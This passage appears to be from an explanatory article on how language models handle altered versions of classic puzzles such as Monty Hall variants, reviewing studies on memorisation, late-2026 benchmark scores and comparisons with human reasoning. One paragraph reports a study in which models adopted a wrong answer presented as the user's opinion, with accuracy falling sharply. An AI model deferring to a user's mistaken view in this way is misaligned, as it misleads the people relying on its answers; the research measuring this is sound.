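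Results outside probability are mixed. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) examined how language models judge sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that it is closed", which are odd to assert even though they could be true. Rewording the sentences or inserting material did not make the models accept them more often, so their judgements didn't depend on having seen the exact wording before.

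*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) used 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which the solver works out the rules of an unfamiliar language from translated examples. When the researchers changed the examples, three leading models sometimes gave answers that contradicted the new versions. The models may have remembered the published solutions or filled the gaps with patterns from well-documented languages. The study doesn't separate these explanations, and the same doubt applies to some of the errors on altered probability puzzles.

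A model can also adopt a ready-made solution from the prompt instead of working out its own. Avena and colleagues added a wrong answer to each problem, presented as the user's opinion. Accuracy fell by 11% when the wrong answer was given alone, by 7% when it came with a faulty argument written by the researchers, and by 34% when the argument was a wrong solution that another language model had produced earlier. Step-by-step reasoning had helped with the counterintuitive problems themselves, but it did not clearly protect against the suggested answers.

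### The models of late 2026

Later models make far fewer mistakes on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reported in November how 18 models did on 544 questions that most people can answer. The team drew its categories from failures that users had posted on social media, including false-premise questions and errors in logic, counting and following instructions. They used a starting question only if at least one of five models from the first half of the year got it wrong at least once in four attempts.

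The five best models in November answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants. When a model had to answer all four correctly on every repeated attempt, the average for those five fell to 86%. Across all 18 models in the study, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

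SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions, including trick questions. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7% on it. The SimpleBench team stated on its website that this beat every model, including Anthropic's Claude Fable at 81.9%, but has since crossed that statement out.

Models therefore fail far less often on easy text questions than when GPT-4o solved one trivial puzzle in five. These tests are indirect evidence about altered classics, because Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions that no model could have memorised. An altered Monty Hall problem is harder in one respect, since a model must set aside an answer it has seen many times. The riddle study did test this, and its scores ranged from 35% to 86%, which suggests that the weakness already varied greatly between models by the first half of 2026.

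### People who know the answer

In the riddle study, people did better on the altered versions than on the originals, the reverse of the language models. Fascendini and colleagues gave six riddles each to 100 adults at Princeton, who solved 51% of the originals and 81% of the altered versions. The participants used a trick on 12% of the altered riddles, whereas the models did so on half.

This doesn't show that people are immune to the mistake. The researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle, so the people had no remembered solution to misapply, while the models had many. A fair comparison would test people who know the famous answer on an altered version.

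The lost sheep puzzle would be a misleading test of people. In Mueser and Granberg's experiments, about 70% of students stayed with their first door whatever the host's rules. If people treated the sheep game the same way, most would make the winning choice, to stay, without understanding why it wins, and would do better than a language model that answered "switch". To test understanding, an experimenter would have to ask for the probability as well as the choice.

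Some earlier experiments suggest what such people would do. Practice with a card game taught people to switch in the Monty Hall problem without understanding why, but switching would not work in the lost sheep puzzle. Burns and Wieth's collider training should help more there, because it teaches why the host's choice carries information. The language models kept using a method that had worked before, as people did in Luchins's water-jar experiment.

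None of these experiments tested people who knew the Monty Hall answer on a version where the host follows different rules. Hall did this to the reporter John Tierney, who switched and lost. Tierney had less chance to avoid the error than a model whose prompt mentions the lost sheep, because Hall hadn't told him the rules had changed.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares people and language models on everyday questions and argues that they share a mechanism. People who got a question wrong tended to get it wrong again later in the session, so their mistakes were not simply lapses of attention. Different models also failed on the same questions. Matching questions to familiar patterns would explain these consistent errors, but so would a shared misunderstanding of the questions.

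Keith Devlin's first response to the puzzle about the boy born on a Tuesday is a clear example of a person answering the original puzzle instead of the altered one. He gave 1/3, the answer to the older puzzle about Mr. Smith.
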